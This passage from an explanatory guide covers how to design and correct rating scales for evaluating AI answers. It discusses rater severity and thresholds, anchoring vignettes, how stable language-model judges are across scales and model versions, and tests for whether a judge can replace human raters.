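The thresholds also show whether each point on the scale is the most likely rating at some level of quality. For that to be true, they must rise from one point to the next. Suppose the threshold between 3 and 4 is 1 and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 0. Then 4 is not the most likely rating for any answer. At a quality of 0.5, for example, with difficulty and severity both 0, a 3 and a 5 are equally likely and a 4 is less likely than either.

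Researchers call such thresholds disordered. Raters may not understand the description of a 4, or the description may cover too narrow a range of quality. The designer can rewrite the description or merge the 4 with a neighbouring point. The thresholds may also be out of order by chance if the sample contains few answers near that level, so it is worth collecting more ratings before changing the scale.

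In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found disordered thresholds in ratings by language models. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered ten questions about each of up to 5,990 social media comments. The questions came from a project that measures hate speech, and most had five possible answers. The thresholds were in order for questions on sentiment and respect, among others. They followed no clear order for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so the models were not using the five answers as five steps on a scale.

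Agreement between the models didn't reveal this fault. On the violence question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, which would normally reassure a researcher. Human raters had trouble with the same scales years earlier, and for their ratings the researchers merged the five points of each of those three questions into two. The rated comments were written by people, so the results don't show how often points fail on scales for AI answers, but a developer who checks only agreement could miss the same fault.

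### A new ranking of OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed OpenAI's dataset of 6,312 news summary ratings, giving each rater a severity and a set of thresholds. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a method that copies an article's first three sentences. Many summaries had only one rater, but they could still make the correction because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and some summaries had two or more raters.

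Quadratic weighted kappa between raters was only 0.31 to 0.50, depending on the quality rated. It was highest for accuracy, where two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time. Kappa was low partly because most scores were near the top of the scale, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. A model trained on summaries of the same kind of news articles came second, and the larger of two models trained on human feedback came third. After the correction, both human-feedback models ranked above every other AI model and the human-written summaries, and T5 came next.

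Rater severity explains only part of the larger human-feedback model's rise in the ranking. The researchers also fitted a statistical model without rater terms, which treated the ratings as ordinal and let the thresholds differ between qualities. Those changes alone moved the larger human-feedback model up to second. It rose further when the researchers included rater terms, which corrected for the strict raters who had scored its summaries.

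There are two reasons to doubt the new ranking. First, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish couldn't estimate a single statistical model that included all 19 sources as a term, so they fitted a separate one for each source. Separate models don't automatically share a zero point, so comparing quality estimates between them is risky. Second, nobody checked the new ranking against evidence from outside the ratings. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and it shows that the choice of correction can determine which AI model ranks first.

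### When severity isn't constant

If we give each rater a single severity score, we assume that a strict rater is equally strict about everything. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this by adding a term for each combination of model and question. In their study, a severe rater is one who is less likely to see a comment as hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, but 30 of the 90 extra terms were significant, so severity did vary with the question for at least some models. The models were especially likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" and generally less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

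A rater might be strict about correctness and generous about tone. Using one offset for both would leave her correctness ratings too low and her tone ratings too high. A developer with enough calibration answers can work out a separate offset for each quality.

Severity can also depend on the form. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, most of the models became more severe, though the change was significant for only four. For one of those, the odds of choosing the next higher point fell by 46%. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, a study of scores from WMT's 2022 competition, reports that small features of the interface can also influence human annotators. An offset measured on one form may therefore be wrong for another.

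The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, from October 2026, lets a rater's severity change during a session. Its severity term for each rating depends partly on the quality of the item the rater scored just before:

expected extra severity = ρ × quality of the previous item

A rater with a positive ρ is stricter after something good, which is a contrast effect, while one with a negative ρ is more generous. The researchers tested the model on 100 people who had each rated ten smells on qualities such as pleasantness. Every set included the same two smells, to link the groups. Some estimates of ρ were large, but they were too uncertain to rule out zero. Ten smells per person are probably too few to measure this habit.

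The change over the session was clearer in how well people told the smells apart. The model multiplies quality differences by a factor that rose from about 0.86 for the first smell to 1.10 around the eighth or ninth. If one smell was a logit better than another, its odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores were about 2.4 times the other's at the start and 3 times at the peak. This supports giving raters practice answers to rate before the real ones.

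Allowing for order improved the model's predictions only slightly. They improved much more when the researchers let a smell's ratings vary by question and by rater, beyond what its general quality and the rater's general severity explained. People differ a lot in which smells they like, so this adjustment may matter less for rating an AI's answer to a factual question than for rating its poem.

### Using the rater's explanation

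Statistical corrections use only the numbers, but many projects also collect written explanations. Suppose one rater gives an answer a 3 and another gives it a 5, and both write that its only fault is a missing warning about queues. They agree about the answer and differ only in how they use the scale.

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to turn raters' explanations into scores. Crowd workers had judged whether AI answers to questions about news articles were complete or were missing minor, major or all information, and had explained why. GPT-4 received the article, the worker's label and explanation, and a list of deductions from 100 points. The deduction was 5 to 30 points for minor gaps, for example, and at least 40 for a major gap. GPT-4 rescored only answers labeled as missing minor or major information,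 because explanations for the other labels rarely contained anything that would change the score.

Three experts applied the same deductions to 145 of the workers' judgements. The table shows how far each method's scores were from the experts' average.

| Method | Average error, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 for the four labels | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 with the explanations but no list of deductions | 12.9 |
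| GPT-4 with the explanations and the list | 8.1 |
| One score per label, averaged from GPT-4's scores | 8.4 |

The last row suggests that most of the gain came from better spacing between the labels. GPT-4's scores averaged about 79 for answers missing minor information and 51 for those missing major information, well above the fixed 70 and 30. Once the labels had better numbers, reading each explanation reduced the error by only 0.3 points.

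The explanations did help to rank answers with the same label. Among answers missing minor information, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.45 with the experts', while a fixed score per label can't rank them. Among answers missing major information, the correlation was only 0.20, but the experts didn't agree much with each other there either.

Agreement between the workers barely changed, going from 0.33 to 0.32, so the method didn't make strict and lenient workers agree more about the order of the answers. This isn't a failure, because Wadhwa and colleagues had aimed to keep real differences of opinion. A practical advantage is that the developer can write the list of deductions after the rating is finished. The method can't help if the explanation is vague or a chatbot wrote it.

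### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can correct for differences in scale use with very little statistics. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" (1) to "unlimited say" (5). They then asked the same question about five invented people, described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. One of them, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, can't vote and suffers in silence. "Anchoring" here means providing a fixed reference point. The vignettes are not anchor descriptions or examples of the anchoring effect.

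The survey covered 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, which had recently voted its ruling party out of office. On the raw scale, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents. The researchers then recoded each person's rating by where it fell among that person's own ratings of the vignettes: below the lowest, equal to it, between the lowest and the next, and so on. This reversed the result. Among the Chinese respondents, 40% had rated their own say below that of Moses.

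For AI answers, calibration answers can serve as vignettes. With two of them, a low one and a high one, the formula is

position = (rating − rating of the low answer) / (rating of the high answer − rating of the low answer)

In the three-rater table, answer 6 can be the low answer and answer 5 the high one. Rater A gave answer 6 a score of 4 and answer 5 a score of 6. Rater B gave them 1 and 5, and rater C gave them 3 and 4.

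| Answer | Position according to A | According to B | According to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Rater A gave answer 1 a 5 and rater B gave it a 3, but both put it halfway between the two calibration answers. Rater C used only two numbers, so every answer falls at one end or the other, and no formula can recover distinctions that C didn't record.

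The formula also solves the earlier problem of raters in one language staying closer to the middle of the scale than raters in another. This habit affects their ratings of the calibration answers and the other answers in the same way, so it cancels out. The developer would need to use the same calibration answers in both languages, translated well enough that their quality is equal.

King and colleagues assume that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. This is easier to accept for AI answers, because a rater judges the calibration answers and the other answers in the same role, often without knowing which is which. They also assume that everyone sees the same level in a vignette, apart from random error. The refusal to give a medicine dose, which divided raters, would therefore make a bad vignette. A follow-up paper, *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*,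 develops methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

### Differences that a correction shouldn't remove

The statistical corrections compare raters with each other, so they can't remove a bias that all the raters share. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) may provide an example. Raw and standardised scores ranked the systems differently. But a human reference translation, which should have come first, ranked last whether workers judged from text alone or from text and audio. Either the reference translation was poor, or the workers shared a preference that standardising couldn't remove.

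A correction can make an accurate rater's scores less accurate. Suppose ten answers all sound convincing, and the rest of the panel gives each of them a 5. One rater checks the facts, finds serious errors in three, and gives those a 2 and the other seven a 5. Her average is 4.1, so she looks strict, and the correction adds 0.9 to all her ratings. The three wrong answers rise to 2.9 and the seven good ones to 5.9, even though she had rated the good ones the same as everyone else.

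The model's prediction errors can reveal such cases. A generally strict rater should score most answers a little below the panel, but this one matches the panel on seven answers and scores far below it on three. Sachdeva and Boudol note that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the scale, rather than adjusting the model to remove it. Here the developer should read the three answers before correcting any scores.

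Strict ratings can also reflect a considered opinion, as seems to have been the case for the psychiatrists who rated answers about mental health. Subtracting their offsets is reasonable for deciding which of two assistants is better, but if the developer wants to know whether either is good enough for people in distress, the harshest psychiatrist's low average may be the most important result. Measuring offsets against agreed expert ratings instead of the panel's average at least keeps the corrected numbers tied to the anchor descriptions.

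Complicated corrections need a lot of data. If each rater has separate thresholds, a panel of 15 using a scale from 1 to 6 has 75 thresholds to estimate. C never gave a 1, 2, 5 or 6, so C's ratings in the table give almost no information about how good an answer must be for C to give it a 5. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested related statistical models in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six AI benchmarks. They found that standard estimation methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were unevenly distributed. The simulations had no human raters, but a small panel with gaps in its data has a similar shortage of information.

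A developer with only a few calibration answers should probably attempt no more than a partial offset for each rater. The developer should also keep the raw ratings and compare the results with and without the correction. If an assistant wins only after the correction, collecting more ratings from raters who score both assistants would be a better way to decide between them than building a more elaborate model.

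## Using language models as raters

A developer who can't afford enough human ratings can have a language model rate the answers. *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit of essay scoring, used 110,571 requests that cost about $460 in total, or less than half a cent each.

The developer gives the model its instructions in a prompt. In a typical prompt, Jo and colleagues described the task, stated the scale in a sentence, added scoring instructions and the text to rate, and asked for a single number in a format that a program can read. For the constructed scale from 1 to 6, the prompt would contain the six anchor descriptions, the rules within the bands, the cap, the user's question and the answer.

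A language model writes by calculating the probability of each possible next piece of text and picking one. When rating an answer, it might have a 60% chance of writing 4 and a 30% chance of writing 5. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at 0 the model almost always writes the most probable number. Many current models also write some reasoning before the number.

A model's 4 may not mean the same as a trained rater's 4. Model judges can score too harshly, avoid the ends of the scale, and let their impression of one quality affect their scores for others (the halo effect), so developers have to check them for the same errors that human raters make.

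### Sixteen scales for the same texts

In October 2026, Jo and colleagues tested how much a model's ratings depend on the scale in the prompt. Five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. Each model used 16 scales, which varied in format (whole numbers or decimals), length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and whether they included negative numbers.

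The researchers converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and divided it into low, middle and high thirds. They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect.

| What changed | Average shift in score | Texts that moved to another third |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| With or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

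A shift of 0.10 is half a point on a scale from 1 to 6. Rounding explains some of the shift. On a three-point scale, rounding evenly spread decimals to whole points would move scores by 0.125 on average, and the shift between formats was 0.146. With 21 points, rounding would move scores by about 0.013, but the shift was still 0.078. Some of that may be chance, because the models didn't run at temperature 0 and might have scored differently a second time even on the same scale.

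Toxicity ratings changed the most, with 29–40% of comments moving to another third, compared with 8–10% of film reviews. The models put about half of the comments in the high third when the scale allowed decimals and negative numbers, but only 12–22% when it didn't allow negative numbers. With negative numbers available, they seem to have used 0 for "not toxic", although the prompt reserved the lowest number for that. A developer who has a model rate helpfulness from −3 to +3 could have the same problem.

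Detailed rubrics, which split each quality into four or five parts, barely changed these shifts. More reasoning reduced them only slightly, by an average of at most 0.016.

Political leaning, sentiment and toxicity are different from answer quality, so the 20% may not apply to ratings of AI answers. But Li and colleagues' experiment included AI answers, and agreement between people and models varied with the range of the scale there too. A developer can score a sample of answers on a second scale and see whether the same assistant still scores highest.

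### Twelve judges and 977 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* reports a pre-registered study, meaning the researcher fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times, with totals from 0 to 1000. People had already scored the essays on websites where students submit practice work.

The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. That 219-point difference would be 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 6. But all twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation would not have seen how much the judges differed in severity.

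Averaging several scores from the same judge doesn't correct for its severity, because a consistent judge is just as severe each time. Nine of the judges were already quite consistent after one request.

A judge's severity can also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researcher reworded the Portuguese instructions, the order of the judges from lenient to severe hardly changed (Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means the same order). The order changed more when the researcher reworded the English instructions for a second set of essays (tau of 0.56).

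The audit also checked for a halo effect in the scores for five separate qualities, such as argument and grammar. When six of the cheaper judges scored all five in one reply, the scores still correlated at about 0.31 after the researcher allowed for the essay's overall quality. Scoring each quality in a separate request reduced the correlation to 0.16.

It is unclear whether model judges show more halo than people. The planned comparison suggested they might, but it used different essays and scoring guides for the two groups. In a later check with the same essays and guides, no judge showed more halo than the worse of two trained human raters. The researcher considers the question open, partly because that check wasn't in the original plan.

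Every change of model version that the audit covered also changed the severity.

| Old and new version | Change in average score, 0–1000 | Equivalent on 1–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.4 |

If a developer tests an assistant in spring with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and in autumn with Sonnet 4.6, the average score could fall by 0.7 points even if the assistant hasn't changed. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and stricter with the next, so the direction of past changes doesn't predict the direction of future ones.

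Subtracting a judge's average offset from its scores reduced the error, and estimating the offset took few human scores. The judges' typical error was 191 points with no correction, 162 with an offset based on 30 human-scored essays, and 160 with one based on 100. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which an offset can't fix. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite put 57% of essays on the wrong side of it before the correction and 26% after.

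### Avoiding the ends of the scale

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, from May 2026, tested four models as judges on the six-point scale of the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment. In this test, a patient draws a clock showing 11:10, and a trained person scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The models scored 597 drawings, about 100 for each point on the scale.

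GPT-5 did best, with 92% of its scores within one point of the human score. That figure counts one-point errors as agreement, and most of GPT-5's errors at the ends of the scale were exactly one point. Of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, it gave 57 a score of 1. Of the 100 that people had scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only three of those 100 a score of 5.

Some errors toward the middle are unavoidable, because a wrong score for a 0 can only be too high and a wrong score for a 5 can only be too low. To allow for that, the researchers compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on human-scored drawings. GPT-5's scores were too close to the middle for 34% of drawings, compared with 26% for the trained model. GPT-5 could give a 5, but it gave one to 26 drawings that people had scored 4 and to only 22 that people had scored 5.

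The researchers then added 30 scored examples to the prompt, five for each point on the scale. In a separate test, they removed the medical terms from the prompt, in case those made the model cautious.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error | Human 0s scored correctly | Human 5s scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of each point | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Same, with 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
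| No medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

Examples helped a lot at the top of the scale and a little at the bottom. The top probably matters more for AI answers, because a judge that rarely gives a 6 will have difficulty distinguishing between two strong assistants.

The essay audit found a less consistent pattern. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. But a very high human score may be partly luck, so any second rater will tend to score that essay lower. The English essays had two human raters, so the researcher could group the essays by one rater's score and compare the judges with the other rater. The judges' scores were still squeezed towards the middle in two of the four sets of essays, but not in the third, and in the fourth they were more spread out than the human scores.

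### More than one defensible rating

All these comparisons treat the human rating as correct, but an answer can have several reasonable ratings. Answer C in the flight example got a 5, but another rater might find nothing worth changing and give it a 6.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. They compare two ways of asking for a rating. With a forced choice, the rater picks one number. With a response set, the rater marks every number that seems reasonable, such as both 5 and 6. The two are related by

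P(rater gives *k*) = Σ P(rater accepts the set *S*) × P(rater picks *k* from *S*)

where the sum covers every possible set of ratings.

If half of the raters give answer C a 5 and half give it a 6, they may disagree, with each rater accepting only the number they chose, or they may all accept either number and have picked one at random. The forced choices are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the response sets (the ratings each rater would accept) from forced choices unless the form has a separate option for each set, such as "5 or 6".

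This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people would accept either a 3 or a 4 for every answer in a test, but pick 3 when they have to choose. One model judge would also accept a 3 or a 4, but picks 4. Another would accept a 2 or a 3, and picks 3. The second judge matches people's choices every time and the first never does, even though the first accepts the same ratings as people. If the developer wants to count the answers that could reasonably get a passing 4, the first judge gives the right count and the second gives zero.

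The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

To compare response sets, the developer asks the judge for its set several times. For each point on the scale, the developer squares the difference between the share of people who accept it and the share of the judge's replies that include it. If 80% of people accept a 5 and 60% of the replies include it, that point contributes 0.04. The average over all points and answers measures how far the judge is from the people. Response sets take raters longer, so it makes sense to collect them only for the answers used to check the judge.

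### Can a judge replace a rater?

A correlation of 0.6 with human ratings may be poor for one task and excellent for another, because people also disagree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the human raters themselves as the standard. Their test works like this:

1. At least three people and the model judge rate the same 50 to 100 answers.
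2. The researcher sets one person's ratings aside. For each answer, the researcher measures how far the judge's rating is from the remaining people's ratings, by squaring the differences, averaging them and taking the square root. The researcher then does the same for the person set aside.
3. ρ(judge) is the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close to the others as that person is. ρ(person) is the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
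4. A paired *t*-test checks whether ρ(judge) is greater than ρ(person) − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is. It is 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

In the table of three raters, A, B and C scored six answers. Suppose a model judge gives the same answers 4, 4, 5, 3, 5 and 3. On answer 1, B gave a 3 and C gave a 4. The root-mean-square distance from those two scores is 0.71 for the judge's 4 and 1.58 for A's 5, so on this answer the judge is closer to B and C than A is.

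| Person set aside | Judge at least as close | Person at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| B | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| C | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Six answers are too few for a real test, but this judge couldn't score higher, because its ratings are the three people's averages, rounded to whole numbers. Calderon and colleagues prove that always giving the people's average rating earns a judge the highest possible score, a ρ(judge) of 1 against everyone. If all three people missed the same factual error, a judge that missed it too would still pass.

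The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. With the plainest prompt, none passed on comparisons of chatbot conversations or ratings of summaries.

Large rating projects rarely have the same people rate every answer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of language model judges for such projects. The test draws a random sample of answers, takes three human ratings of each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's rating. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement, and repeats the process 300 times with new samples. The judge passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

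In one dataset of summary ratings, the human alpha was 0.60, which is a disagreement of 0.40. Disagreement could rise to 0.44, so alpha had to stay above 0.56. Alpha averaged 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement and 0.54 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%), though this figure is slightly inflated because each judge had several attempts at the same data. Judges that could pass usually needed only about 100 items to do so.

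The researchers advise using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2, because when people hardly agree with each other, even a judge that picks ratings at random can pass. This threshold rules out at least one of the aspects of mental health answers on which the three psychiatrists disagreed.

Both tests check whether a judge could replace one human rater, but many developers want to replace all of them. When ten people rate the answers, their leniency and severity partly cancel out. If a single model does all the rating and is a point too severe, every score is a point too low. A judge can therefore pass because the human raters vary a lot, and still give averages that are far too high or too low.

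### A procedure for checking a judge

Before the check, the developer fixes the model version, prompt, scale and temperature, since changing any of them may change the ratings. The developer then collects human ratings of about 130 answers, 30 for working out a correction and 100 for testing the corrected judge. The answers should come from every assistant in the comparison and cover all six points of the scale. At least three trained people should rate each answer without seeing the judge's rating, and mark any other numbers they would accept.

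The developer then compares the judge's ratings with people's average ratings on offset (the difference between the averages), spread (the standard deviations) and order (the correlation). In this made-up example, people's average ratings for six answers are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each judge has a different fault.

| | Ratings | Offset | Standard deviation | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
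| People | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | | 1.87 | |
| Judge P | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −0.83 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| Judge Q | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Judge R | 3, 1, 6, 2, 5, 4 | 0 | 1.87 | 0.37 |

Judge P rates answers too low, and adding 0.83 to its ratings mostly fixes that. Judge Q's ratings are too close to the middle, so they also need stretching, or its prompt needs examples of a 1 and a 6. Judge R's ratings have the right average and spread but put the answers in the wrong order. Shifting or stretching them can't change that order, so the developer needs a better prompt or another model.

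The developer should also calculate the offset separately for each assistant, because a difference in offsets can change which assistant scores highest. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* cites research showing that models tend to give their own output higher scores, so this check is especially important for an assistant built on the same model as the judge.

The developer needs to repeat the check whenever the model version, prompt, scale or kind of task changes. Scheduled checks also help if another company hosts the judge, because that company can change the model behind a name without notice. The developer should store the judge's old ratings, since the old version may become unavailable. During the essay audit, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from the researcher's account.

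A quick first test after an update is to have the new version rate some of the same answers and compare its ratings with the stored ones. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* points, the developer needs roughly

*n* = 8 × (*s*/*d*)²

answers, where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes in individual ratings. If *s* is 0.5, detecting a shift of a quarter of a point takes 32 answers. In the essay audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change needed about 100.

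If the ratings have shifted, the developer has the new version rate all 130 answers and works out a new correction. The developer can keep the same human ratings until the assistants have improved so much that their new answers no longer resemble the old ones.

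## Summarising ratings and comparing models

Developers usually want to summarise ratings with one or two numbers, but this can lose information, as an early study of ChatGPT shows. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (2023), Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues had 33 physicians from 17 specialties write medical questions with clear answers in current guidelines. Each physician then scored the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers to their own questions from 1 to 6. The model was GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date, but the way to read them hasn't changed.

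| Point | Label | Answers out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely incorrect | 15 |
| 2 | More incorrect than correct | 21 |
| 3 | Approximately equal correct and incorrect | about 16 |
| 4 | More correct than incorrect | about 24 |
| 5 | Nearly all correct | 33 |
| 6 | Completely correct | 71 |

Goodman and colleagues don't say how many answers got a 3 and how many got a 4, but they report enough to work out that at most 40 answers got a 3 or a 4. The split in the table is the one that gives their average of 4.4, and it also gives their standard deviation of 1.7.

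Only about 24 of the 180 answers were rated "more correct than incorrect", the label closest to their average score of 4.4. About two in five were completely correct, and 36, or one in five, were mostly or completely wrong. The median, the middle score when all the scores are put in order, was 5. It represents an ordinary answer better than the average does, but it doesn't show how many answers were bad.

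The counts also show an error in the article. Goodman and colleagues give the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the scores, as 1.0 to 6.0. For the lower end to be 1, about 45 answers would need to have scored 1, and only 15 did. The counts give a range of 3 to 6, the same range the article reports for descriptive and yes-or-no questions separately. The 1.0 looks like a misprint, and it is still in the copy in the US National Library of Medicine's archive.

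The labels measure how much of an answer is right, not how much harm it could do. ChatGPT put a melanoma at stage IA instead of IB and got a 1, because the stage was the whole answer. A list of oral antibiotics got a 3, even though it left out one of the most important ones and included drugs not available by mouth.

Goodman and colleagues repeated 34 of the 36 questions that ChatGPT had answered worst, one to two and a half weeks after first asking them. The average rating for these answers rose from 1.6 to 3.9, and they suggest that updates to the model may explain the rise. Much of it could also be due to chance. ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts, so if you repeat only the questions it answered worst, most of the answers will improve even if the model hasn't. Some of the 71 perfect answers would probably have got worse, but the researchers didn't repeat those questions.

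The test of GPT-4 was fairer because it repeated all 44 questions in a separate set on melanoma and immunotherapy, regardless of their first scores. The average rose from 5.2 to 5.7, but the median was 6 both times, so medians alone would not have shown the improvement. Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models on the same six labels, and with GPT-4 already at 5.7, newer models would have little room to score higher.

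### When averages mislead

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at every article in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". All the articles that analysed ordinal data used methods that treat the numbers as measurements with equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke showed that such methods can find a difference that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or put two groups in the wrong order. Averaging several ratings doesn't fix this.

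Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give three reasons: the steps may be unequal, the ratings may pile up at one end, and the groups may differ in how much their underlying quality varies. The last is the least obvious, so here is a made-up example with two assistants.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average rating | Average hidden quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady assistant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
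| Erratic assistant | 3% | 5% | 10% | 16% | 20% | 46% | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The example assumes that each answer has a quality that nobody sees directly, and that a rater turns it into a number by comparing it with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. Each assistant's answer quality follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the steady assistant and 2 for the erratic one. The erratic assistant has the higher average quality but the lower average rating, because an answer far above the top threshold still gets only a 6, while a bad answer can get a 1.

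An ordered regression works backwards from the ratings to the hidden quality. In its commonest form, the probability of a rating *k* is

P(rating = *k*) = Φ((τ*ₖ* − μ)/σ) − Φ((τ*ₖ*₋₁ − μ)/σ)

Here μ is the assistant's average hidden quality, σ is its standard deviation, and τ*ₖ* is the threshold between *k* and *k* + 1. Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its centre. The thresholds on either side of a 5 are one standard deviation below and above the steady assistant's average, so the probability that it gets a 5 is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68.

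Software finds the thresholds and averages that best fit the ratings, and the thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. The hidden scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the analyst has to set them, for instance by giving one assistant an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simplest version of the model gives every assistant the same spread, but an example like this one requires letting the spreads differ. The many-facet Rasch model, used to correct for strict and lenient raters, belongs to the same family.

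An ordered regression would rank the erratic assistant higher, but that isn't always the better conclusion. The ranking depends on the part of the bell curve above the top threshold. The regression places 27% of the erratic assistant's answers above 6.5 in hidden quality, which raters couldn't record because the scale stopped at 6. If a 6 means "completely correct", as it did for the physicians, an answer can't be more correct than that, and the average rating of 4.8 is the fairer summary. If a 6 means that the rater can't think of anything worth changing, some 6s may well be much better than others.

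Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, think researchers should compare the share of ratings at or below each point on the scale before choosing between means and medians. If one assistant has the smaller share at every point, it is ahead whatever numbers are assigned to the points. The steady assistant has 16% of its ratings at 4 or below, against 34% for the erratic one, but 84% at 5 or below, against 54%. The steady assistant is better at avoiding mediocre answers and the erratic one is better at producing excellent ones, so we can't decide which is better from a single number. A developer of a medical assistant would probably choose the steady one, and someone who wants ideas for a slogan might prefer the other.

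Averages still have several advantages. If two assistants' hidden qualities follow bell curves with the same spread, the better one has the smaller share of ratings at or below every point, so its expected average is higher under any increasing numbering. The example produced the wrong order because the spreads differed fourfold. Jones (2021) cites work from 1983 that found little loss from ordinary regression on scales with at least five points, but also notes that more recent work has found serious errors. Averages also pick up changes that medians miss, as they did with GPT-4, and nearly everyone understands them. A sensible routine is to look at the full distribution first, report the average if the cumulative shares don't cross, and run an ordered regression as a check when ratings cluster at the top or one assistant is much more variable.

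### A case against averaging

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use ideas from economics to argue against averaging ratings. They treat a model as a lottery over possible texts and a rating as an estimate of how much a person values one text. Under this framing, ranking models by average rating matches people's real preferences only if several assumptions hold.

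Averaging ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal and that rounding does no harm. Suppose every answer from model X has a quality of 4.4, while half of Y's answers have a quality of 3.6 and half 4.6. X is better on average, at 4.4 against 4.1, but if raters round to whole numbers, X averages 4 and Y averages 4.5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this reversal is possible only when the true gap is less than one point, and they note that such gaps are common when a new model is a small improvement on an old one.

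In practice rounding is a minor problem. The example works only because each model's answers fall on one or two exact values. If the scores for an assistant's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 points or more, rounding them to whole numbers changes their average by less than 0.02, except near the ends of the scale.

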